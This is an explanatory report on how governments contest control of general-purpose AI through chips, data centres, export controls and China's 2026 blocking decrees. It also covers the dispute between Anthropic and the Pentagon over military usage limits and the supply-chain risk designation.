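# Control of General-Purpose AI: Companies Between Competing Governments

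## What is being contested and by whom

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of civilian and military work without being built for any one of them. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and private companies build and run nearly all of them. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. Governments now treat the models, and the chips that run them, as instruments of national power. A company that sells such a model may therefore face a home government that wants to command it, a rival government that wants to shut it out, and foreign customers who fear losing access to the model.

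### One model for a bank, a hospital and a military planner

A developer trains a model with software that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model can produce useful text and computer code. Further training gets it to follow instructions. No part of the weights is set aside for banking or for war. A bank can give the model a loan contract and ask which clauses expose it to losses. A hospital can give the same model a patient's records and ask for a summary that flags conflicting drugs. A military planner can give it two hundred field reports and ask which supply road is likely to close next week. In each case the model does much the same work. It reads long, untidy documents, picks out what matters, draws an inference and writes it up. Only the documents and the tools that the customer connects are different.

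A government can permit the sale of airliners and forbid the sale of bombers because they are different machines. General-purpose AI is not so easily divided. A seller can train the model to refuse some requests, write limits into the contract, monitor how customers behave, or give one customer a version that refuses less. These measures restrict use, but every version shares the same underlying ability, so somebody has to decide which uses to allow and then enforce that decision. A developer can try to leave out some narrow knowledge, such as knowledge about dangerous pathogens, but it cannot make the model bad at reading field reports while keeping it good at reading patient records.

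The use of AI in routine government work raises the stakes further. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, that an algorithm in public administration can determine who receives services and where authorities direct enforcement. A state worried about losing access to AI is therefore concerned about its welfare offices as well as its army.

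### The layers of supply, and who can switch them off

**Chips.** Nvidia, a US company, designs but does not manufacture the chips that provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, are the main suppliers of the fast memory used with these chips. Chip design, fabrication and memory are each a chokepoint, a part of the supply network that many depend on but few control.

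The US government is in the strongest position because it can use export controls, which are laws requiring permission before goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Scarcity strengthens its position, since chip production now limits how fast anyone can build AI computing capacity and new factories take years, as CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) explains. China can also restrict supplies that US chipmakers need. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers at more than 5 percent, and its share of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors at about 90 percent. China probably has less leverage, however, because *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, rates it as 2.7 times as exposed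 to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A cut-off by either country works slowly, because it stops new shipments while the chips already installed keep running.

**Data centres** house the chips. A data centre's operator can disconnect a customer at once, and the state where the data centre stands can order the operator to do so. An enemy can also attack the data centre, and Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. Song and colleagues count only 32 countries that host data centres built for AI, which leaves about 160 dependent on data centres in other countries. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models, so a developer that can cut off its customers may itself be cut off by the company that owns the chips.

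A model's weights are files that can be copied. While a developer keeps them secret, it decides who may run the model. Once it publishes them for anyone to download, which makes them open weights, it can no longer control who runs the model. Its government can forbid future releases but cannot recall the copies already made.

With **hosted access**, the weights stay on the provider's computers and customers send requests over the internet. This was the most common way to release a notable model in 2025. Stanford HAI found that developers offered 45 of 95 such models through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The provider can end the service at any time, and a government with authority over the provider can make it do so. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most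 advanced models for almost three weeks, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

**Skilled staff.** Governments can reduce the supply of skilled staff, though not quickly. They can refuse visas, and export controls that cover knowledge can keep a company's foreign employees away from its most sensitive work. The supply can also fall for other reasons. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone, although the country still has more of them than any other.

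The most important difference in this list is between a downloaded model and a hosted one. If a tax authority downloads open weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer cannot see or refuse its requests. A developer that objects to how the authority uses the model can complain, or sue if the licence forbids that use, but the model keeps working. However, the authority must buy chips, hire people who can run them, and do without improvements that the developer chooses not to publish. If the authority rents hosted access instead, it needs little equipment and gets the newest model as soon as the provider offers it. But the provider can change the model, refuse some requests or close the account, and its home government (that of the country where it is incorporated or based) can order it to do any of these things.

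### Three meanings of sovereignty

Sovereignty over AI is a state's power to decide how AI is used in its territory, to decide how its own forces use it, and to keep using it when others object. In public debate, people often treat these three powers as one.

One part of the sovereignty being contested is authority over firms at home. A government has this authority if it can license a developer, inspect it or order it to stop selling, whether or not the government's army uses the product.

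Unrestricted use of AI by the state's own forces is also contested. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (February 2026), Froman, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked whether a state is truly sovereign if a private firm can constrain its use of a decisive military technology. In its dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, the Pentagon took the position that it is not. Froman also asked whether the people remain sovereign if their government uses such models without restraint. That question is more about democracy than rivalry between states, but it is a large part of why some companies want limits.

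The remaining part is freedom from foreigners cutting off access to AI. This is nearly the only issue for most countries, which have no frontier developer of their own to quarrel with. Froman found it was the main worry at the AI summit India hosted in New Delhi that same month.

Writers disagree about what this freedom requires. Clancy and Naugle define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They compare it to air power, where a country that buys its fighters abroad relies on a foreign partner for the next generation, and one that flies from a borrowed airfield may lose access to it. They propose measuring a nation's sovereignty by the share of its computing power and available frontier models that is domestic. Song and colleagues think full self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries and a poor goal in any case. For them, sovereignty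 is "agency and choice," meaning real options among suppliers and a fallback if access fails. They add that a country that cuts itself off from the best systems grows weaker.

The air-power comparison fits chips and hosted access well but open weights badly, since a downloaded foreign model is more like an aircraft that its maker has handed over and anyone can copy for free. A domestic-share measure would still count that model as a dependence. On the other hand, Song and colleagues' options are only as good as the alternatives, and if every good supplier answers to the same government, choosing among them gives little protection against that government.

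A measure can serve one kind of sovereignty and damage another. For example, a middle-sized country's defence ministry might rent the best foreign model from a supplier that accepts every lawful use. Its forces would then work without a company's restrictions, but the supplier's home government could end the service with one order. Moving to a weaker model on the ministry's own machines would remove that danger but give its forces a worse tool.

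### Where the computing power and the money are

The most widely cited estimate is that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China about 15 percent, and all other countries 10 percent. Froman used it in February 2026, and Song and colleagues gave similar numbers a month earlier. The estimate comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of known AI chip clusters, which probably misses a good deal of capacity in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), working from Epoch AI's data, warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

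On 27 October 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate based on customs records, which track chips rather than buildings. Of all the AI computing power added since 2022, 72 percent ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The 72 percent figure can't be compared with the earlier estimate of 75 percent because the two measure different things. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from Taipei that the US share is rising by the newer method, reaching 78 percent of the computing power added worldwide in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher, at about 18 percent, in a simple count of chips, because many of its chips are weaker models.

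China's true share is still uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. Its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counting chips in China also leaves out those that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which US rules generally allowed when Epoch AI made its estimate in April 2026. A rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Even if China's share were 20 percent rather than 10, the United States would still have more than three times as much.

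AI computing power is more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and they are still buying more. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes the developer xAI) at as much as $828 billion, compared with a total US defence budget of roughly $1 trillion.

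Private investment is even more lopsided. Stanford HAI found that investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China and $5.9 billion in the United Kingdom. The Chinese figure excludes state money, a serious omission because government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

The US government spends little by comparison. Stanford HAI puts its public contracts and grants for AI at a total of about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, presumably excluding classified work. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. For now, a government that wants a frontier model has to get it from a company.

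### The parties

The US government is both a customer and a regulator in these disputes, mainly through the Pentagon and the Commerce Department respectively. The Commerce Department administers export controls. The government's two roles sometimes conflict. The Chinese government directs its AI industry more openly. Song and colleagues describe its approach as treating AI as a strategic public good. It offers other countries affordable, ready-made AI infrastructure that ties them to Chinese technology and standards.

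States that depend on foreign AI have less power, but they still have choices. According to Song and colleagues, the United Arab Emirates obtained advanced US computing power by accepting US export controls and limits on its collaboration with China. Singapore deals with both sides. Europe has announced about $47 billion of investment in AI infrastructure, which Froman compared with the $650 billion or more that US firms were then planning to spend in 2026 alone.

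The companies involved include model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The most important chipmakers are Nvidia and TSMC. Huawei is China's main alternative, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own the data centres and rent them out. Some firms belong to several of these groups. Google designs chips, operates data centres and develops frontier models, so a government can put pressure on it through three lines of business, compared with one for a smaller developer.

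Each of these companies has a home government, and most also have customers, suppliers or staff under another government's authority. What can a company do when more than one government claims authority over it?

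## How a company becomes the place where governments compete

The US and Chinese governments can give orders to companies that have staff, suppliers or customers in both countries, but not to each other. The US government cannot order the Chinese army to stop using AI, for example, and the Chinese government cannot order the US Commerce Department to drop its chip controls. A government that wants to weaken a rival or change its behaviour therefore looks for a company that it can give orders to and that the rival depends on.

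One government tells the company to stop supplying a rival government, or to hand over what it knows about the rival's dealings. The company usually obeys, because a heavy fine or a ban at home would cost it more than the lost business. The rival can seldom punish the government that gave the order, so it punishes the company through whatever it can reach, such as an office, a bank balance, a supply contract or a manager who needs a visa. The rival may also pass a law in advance that forbids companies to obey such orders. The company then cannot obey both governments, and its decision depends largely on which one can hurt it more, and how soon.

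### What gives a government a hold on a company

Every company is incorporated under some country's law, and that country's government has the strongest hold over it. Its courts can fine the company, freeze its accounts or send its directors to prison. A government also has a weaker hold over foreign companies with staff in its territory. An engineer in Shanghai is subject to Chinese law even if her employer is foreign, and the authorities can question her, copy her files or stop her from leaving. Executives who live abroad risk less, but the government can refuse them entry, which makes it hard to run a business there.

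A government can also reach a company indirectly. A government that controls a supplier can withhold something the company cannot replace, as China could withhold rare earths from US chipmakers. US export controls can cover a machine from the Netherlands or a chip from Taiwan if the maker used American software or equipment. A government with a large market can shut companies out of it. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) recounts that when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored sanctions, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some with no presence in the United States. Those firms could not ignore the sanctions, mainly because the United States is so important to the global financial network.

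Most of this has happened to ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. US pressure on Europe has kept those machines out of China, and in October 2026 Congress was advancing a bill to stop ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron from selling China an older type as well. If ASML complies, China might deny it rare earths, according to a New Yorker article quoted in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026).

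Some AI companies are more exposed in this way than others. A model developer with no staff, assets or customers in China gives the Chinese government little to seize, though it still needs chips that contain Chinese materials. A chipmaker or cloud company that does business in both countries has much more to lose.

### Who has the upper hand

The idea that companies take part in diplomacy is much older than the present contest over AI. In *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), John Stopford and Susan Strange drew on studies of Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya to describe a three-sided diplomacy in which states bargained with other states and with firms, and firms bargained with one another. In *States, Firms and Diplomacy* (1992), Strange argued that governments and academics alike had to recognize the growing importance of firms. In *Revisiting Rival States* (2005), Stopford recalled their main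 point that states had come to compete more for control over the means of creating wealth than for control over territory. Governments that once distrusted multinationals now offered them generous incentives. On this account, a company that several governments want is in a good position to bargain.

Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) goes much further. Eurasia Group is a consultancy founded by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who has argued that the largest technology companies are powers in their own right. The paper describes a "technopolar" order in which those companies rival states as the main players in international affairs, because they set the rules in digital space, where governments have little control, and supply more and more of the infrastructure that economies run on. Its examples include social media companies deciding whether to remove political leaders, and cybersecurity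 and satellite firms helping Ukraine resist the Russian invasion.

The claim that digital space lies outside government control is weak, because models run on chips in buildings that the local police can find. The second reason is stronger, because governments do depend on what these companies supply. But that dependence gives a government a motive to control a company as well as a reason to treat it gently.

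Farrell and Newman think at least a few governments have the upper hand. They draw on research showing that large networks tend to produce a few hubs with far more connections than the rest, and that the imbalance lasts. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect," named after a prison design in which a guard can see every cell) or to cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect"). They call it "weaponized interdependence" when a state uses a network in either way to coerce others. Farrell and Newman were disagreeing with scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had argued that global networks make countries depend on one another, so that coercion hurts both sides, and that lopsided networks would even out as new hubs appeared.

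In *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman 2026), Farrell says the idea came out of earlier work on privacy disputes between the United States and Europe. Part of that work concerned SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. SWIFT is a Belgian company, so the United States needs its allies' agreement to use the system fully, but together they can both watch transfers and cut users off. On the internet, by contrast, the United States could oblige the companies at the centre to hand over information with or without its allies' agreement, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another country's removal from the network. A state therefore needs both authority over the hub and the laws and agencies to use that authority.

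Hosted AI is suited to both effects because every request passes through the provider. The United States also now has some of the legal tools it lacked for the internet. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was based on existing export controls.

For two decades the United States was the main user of such weapons. In August 2025, Farrell and Newman wrote in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the country was finding out what it is like to have them used against it. Farrell gave the example of rare earths in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had acknowledged that China had "cornered the market", and the US government was scaling back its own threats so that vital supplies would keep coming.

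*The Chokepoint Trap*, an October 2026 essay by Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan, considers what happens when many countries build up such power at once. They expect a security dilemma, in which one country arms for its own safety, its neighbours feel threatened and arm too, and all end up less safe. Farrell explains that policymakers count the chokepoints they hold and those that others hold over them, but neglect how others will respond. The European Union is the one major economic power that still has trouble competing in this way, because it divides authority between Brussels and the member states. As more countries gain this power, more governments can harm a company that disobeys their orders.

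The theory of state platform capitalism gives less weight to the struggle between governments and companies than to their common interest in expanding. A platform here is a digital service on which other people do business, such as an app store, a payment system or a cloud, under rules its owner writes. The US and Chinese governments want to extend those rules abroad because they bring data and influence. The owners want subsidies, public contracts and protection from foreign regulators, so each side strengthens the other. For example, a 2024 US law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban also helped TikTok's American competitors. US officials also worry that China could disrupt trade through LOGINK, Chinese software for managing shipping data that Chinese-owned ports typically use, though they do not allege that it has done so.

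These accounts differ on what happens when a company and its home government disagree. In the technopolar account, the company often gets its way. Farrell and Newman would expect the government to win if it has a suitable law, Stopford and Strange would expect a bargain, and under the theory of state platform capitalism the conflict should be minor. Farrell and Newman's account fits the June order best, since Anthropic withdrew the models. But the order tested only whether a government can make a company stop providing models. A company can comply with such an order the same day, while building a better model or adapting one for an army takes months of skilled work by people who can resign. Farrell and Newman studied networks that are valuable because everyone is connected to them, so a government that controls the connection controls most of the value. Much of a frontier developer's value,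 however, lies in its next model, which no government can seize because it does not exist yet. A company therefore probably has more room to bargain over what it will make than over whom it must stop serving.

### China's decrees against obeying foreign orders

A blocking law forbids or punishes compliance with another country's sanctions or export controls. China has had one since January 2021, when its commerce ministry issued the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021). In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added two decrees with wider reach. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes them as organising and selectively expanding tools that China has developed since 2020.

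Chinese commentary presents the decrees as self-defence. *特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, starts with the US Treasury secretary's warning that Chinese banks that held Iranian money would face secondary sanctions, which penalise outsiders for dealing with the main target. The commentary compares Chinese companies in that position to bystanders splashed with blood at somebody else's fight.

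Decree 834 concerns supply chains. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 31 March, according to Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers*, and the government published it on 7 April. Article 15 lets the authorities investigate a foreign organisation or individual that breaks off normal dealings with Chinese companies, or discriminates against them, and so damages their supply chains. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, explains in *中国『産業チェーン・サプライチェーンの安全に関する国務院の規定』を公布* (2026) that investigators can question those involved and copy their documents. Article 13 provides for action against anyone who unlawfully gathers information about supply chains inside China. That could make it risky for a foreign company to verify who its Chinese customers are, as export controls require.

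Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) warns that the decree subjects companies' own commercial conduct to scrutiny, as well as the measures of foreign governments. An AI provider that dropped its Chinese customers under its own policy could therefore face an investigation, even if no foreign government had required it to.

Decree 835, which deals with foreign laws that apply outside the country that made them, took effect on 13 April. CISTEC's *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026) reports that the State Council adopted the decree on 7 April and published it on 13 April. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), appeared on 13 April and states that the rules take effect upon publication. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations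 on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* also gives 13 April as the effective date, but White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* gives 7 April.

The central rule, Article 6 of Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), bars any organization or individual from implementing "improper" foreign measures of this kind or helping to implement them. The justice ministry leads in deciding which measures are improper. It considers whether a measure breaks international law, whether the foreign country has a proper connection to the conduct it is regulating, whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies, and "other factors". The ministry may then announce its finding, but it doesn't have to. Reed Smith read the ban as applying once the ministry has identified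 a measure, but there is some doubt because the sentence containing the ban doesn't mention identification.

The decree also does not list any foreign law as improper. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation* (2026) notes that this discretion lets the Chinese government hold its findings in reserve without upsetting current diplomacy. A company therefore has to plan for a ban that the government may never issue.

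The ban covers people and organisations outside China as well as inside it, according to 郑, 应 and colleagues (2026), in *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定*. Article 4 also asserts China's right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection to China. The decree therefore targets only the extraterritorial laws that China considers improper. If China and another state both claim authority over the same conduct, 郑, 应 and colleagues suggest that the states settle the matter by treaty or consultation, but they don't say what a company should do in the meantime.

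The most severe penalty for a foreign company is being put on the new malicious entity list, which Article 8 creates for foreigners who promote or help implement an improper measure. The government can freeze a listed company's assets in China, ban its imports, exports and investments, forbid anyone in China to do business with it or send it data, fine it, and deport its staff or refuse them visas. It can extend these penalties to organisations that the listed company controls or helps to run, so one subsidiary's decision can hurt the whole group.

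Officials can also take milder steps. They can summon a company for an interview, order it to correct its conduct, or issue a prohibition order that names it and forbids it to carry out a particular foreign measure. Violating such an order can lead to fines, exclusion from government contracts, limits on trade and data transfers, and a ban on leaving China. Serious cases can become criminal. Separately, Article 14 lets a Chinese citizen or company that suffers losses sue whoever implemented the measure. China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions already allowed similar suits, and White & Case mentions one publicly reported case of a Chinese firm suing under that law.

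Article 6 also provides for exemptions. An applicant must show that special circumstances make compliance with the foreign measure genuinely necessary, and must give the facts, the reasons and the scope of compliance it needs. If the authorities agree, it may comply within a specified scope. Only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply, which should include a subsidiary registered in China but would not include its American parent.

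China issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, after the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies, including Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, for allegedly taking part in trade in Iranian oil. The commerce ministry forbade Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions. The ministry did not cite Decree 835, which was less than three weeks old. According to Reed Smith, the order rested on the 2021 rules and several broader laws. The order is evidence that China will now use a blocking law, but not yet of how it will use the new decree. It was also fairly narrow, since it protected only the five named companies and applied to people and organisations in China's jurisdiction. The ministry added that the order did not weaken the protection of foreign-invested companies.

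### One customer and two laws

Suppose a US cloud company rents AI computing power in Singapore to a Chinese maker of industrial robots. The cloud company also has a subsidiary in Shanghai with sixty engineers and salespeople. The US Commerce Department refuses the cloud company a licence to keep supplying the robot maker, so US law requires the company to end the service. The robot maker can no longer run its design software and complains to the Chinese authorities.

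If the cloud company carries on, it risks the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Even without intent, the Commerce Department can impose a civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also take away the company's right to export, which would be far worse for a global cloud company than the fine.

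| What the company does | Risk in the United States | Risk in China |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps serving the customer | Fines, loss of the right to export, prison for those responsible | None from the decrees |
| Keeps serving while it asks the Commerce Department to reconsider | The same, until it has a licence | None from the decrees |
| Ends the service and cites US law | None | Interview, order to restore the service, lawsuit by the customer; at worst, a place on the malicious entity list |
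| Ends the service and cites a business reason | None | Investigation under Decree 834, claim for breach of contract; the risks above if officials do not believe the reason |
| Suspends the service while its subsidiary applies for an exemption | None | The risks of ending the service until the authorities agree, and again if they refuse |
| Closes the Shanghai subsidiary, then ends the service | None | Loss of its business in China, lawsuit by the customer, bans on entry; fewer assets for the government to freeze |

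The subsidiary can apply for the exemption, but the exemption may not cover closing the account. The engineers who close it probably work for the parent company in the United States, and the procedure doesn't mention foreign companies. Applying would also give the Chinese authorities a written statement that the group intends to obey US law.

A careful contract helps only a little. White & Case warn that a foreign company may be unable to cite its duties under an "improper" foreign measure as a reason to end a contract with a Chinese partner. If a Chinese partner, such as a reseller in Shenzhen, has promised the cloud company that it will follow US export controls, it may have to choose between breaking that promise and breaking Chinese law.

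Most US companies in this position would probably obey US law, because the American penalty is heavy and fairly predictable, while the Chinese one depends on a decision that officials may never take. *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (CTILS, August 2026) presents Decree 835 as restrained legislation, and the narrow order of May is consistent with that. The decrees could still change what companies do. A company that used to drop every Chinese customer who looked risky now has a reason to drop only those that US law requires it to. It also has a reason to keep fewer people and assets in Shanghai, which the Chinese government would not want.

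### Five courses open to a company

Many companies try to avoid choosing between governments. *Geostrategic globalization* (2024), an article on how multinational companies respond to the rivalry between the United States and China, finds that most either hedge or take a side. Those that hedge try to stay out of the rivalry and keep business in both countries. The others align themselves with a state's strategic aims in return for patronage such as subsidies and public contracts. The article adds that production networks bridging the two countries slow the break-up of the world economy, while companies that take sides speed it up.

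AI companies have taken five courses, and the distinction fits some of them better than others. In two of them, the company aligns with its home government and gives up most of the rival government's business. It can keep its own limits on what its home government may do with the model, and so decide for itself when a lawful use is still a bad one, or it can allow every lawful use and leave that judgment to the government.

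Selling to both sides is the clearest form of hedging. Nvidia has tried to do this with its chips, which requires the continued permission of two governments. Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, moved to Singapore. Such a move is harder to classify because it can be an attempt to stay neutral or a way of changing sides. Relocating quickly changes where a company is incorporated, but its founders, engineers and technology may keep their ties to the old country for years.

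The remaining option is to hand control to customers by publishing a model's weights or installing the model on machines the customers run. This differs somewhat from hedging or taking sides because the company gives up some of its own power to cut customers off, so that a government has less to gain by ordering it to use that power.

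## Serving the home government under the company's own limits

In 2017 Google began working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When employees found out, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to promise never to build technology for war. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms, but it kept selling other services to the armed forces.

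Google removed both exclusions in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with the same values should build AI that supports national security. In December 2025 Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. Project Maven had continued without Google. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, came to supply the project's main system, whose models included Anthropic's Claude.

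Anthropic sought military work, including classified work, and tried to keep a few uses off limits rather than withdraw as Google had.

### The contract and its two restrictions

Neither side disputes most of the early history, which Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, versions of Claude made for national security customers. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

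Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for commercial customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in the dispute, Judge Gregory Katsas gave an example of lethal autonomous warfare in which Claude alone identifies a military target, decides that the criteria for an attack are satisfied and launches the strike. The policy would presumably have allowed a system in which Claude suggests targets and an officer decides.

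Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the policy, Anthropic might never have known, and if it had found out, it could only have complained or gone to court.

Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a set of general principles that it calls a constitution. A trained refusal takes effect at once, even if no one at Anthropic knows about the request. The difference between a limit that exists only in writing and one trained into the model later mattered a good deal in court.

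### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they couldn't agree.

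On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Exempting Anthropic would now have meant departing from general policy, and other suppliers might have asked for the same exemption.

The dispute had also become public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on the abuse of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as refusing to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

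The two men met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

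The two threats make sense together as bargaining, because one would take away Anthropic's customers and the other its choice of terms. Otherwise, it is hard to believe both at once, since it would be strange to conscript a supplier that might sabotage the army.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access demanded. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

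At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have forced Amazon to stop either selling cloud services to the Pentagon or renting computing power to Anthropic.

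Michael formally set out the government's reasons afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions, and had become increasingly hostile in the press while private talks were under way. He added that, during active military operations, its leadership had questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract clearly allowed. He concluded that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile company, which could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

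Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic twice, under two laws with similar purposes. They differ in a few words and procedures that later shaped the litigation.

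| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The annual defence act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the danger | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct feared | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
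| What the government may do | Exclude the supplier from work on sensitive national security systems | Exclude the supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts for the information technology covered |
| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, with a chance to respond; in urgent cases this can come later |
| Where to challenge it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

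Under either law, the official must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law authorises a ban on all commerce between defence contractors and a supplier. In court, the Justice Department described the section 3252 designation as much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers accepted that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. The lawyers also accepted that contractors could use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon security system, unless the department separately told them not to.

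Anthropic had to bring two cases because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It filed both on 9 March. The California case covered the section 3252 designation and the two orders posted online.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic won the first ruling. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended both orders and the section 3252 designation, restoring the position before 27 February. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

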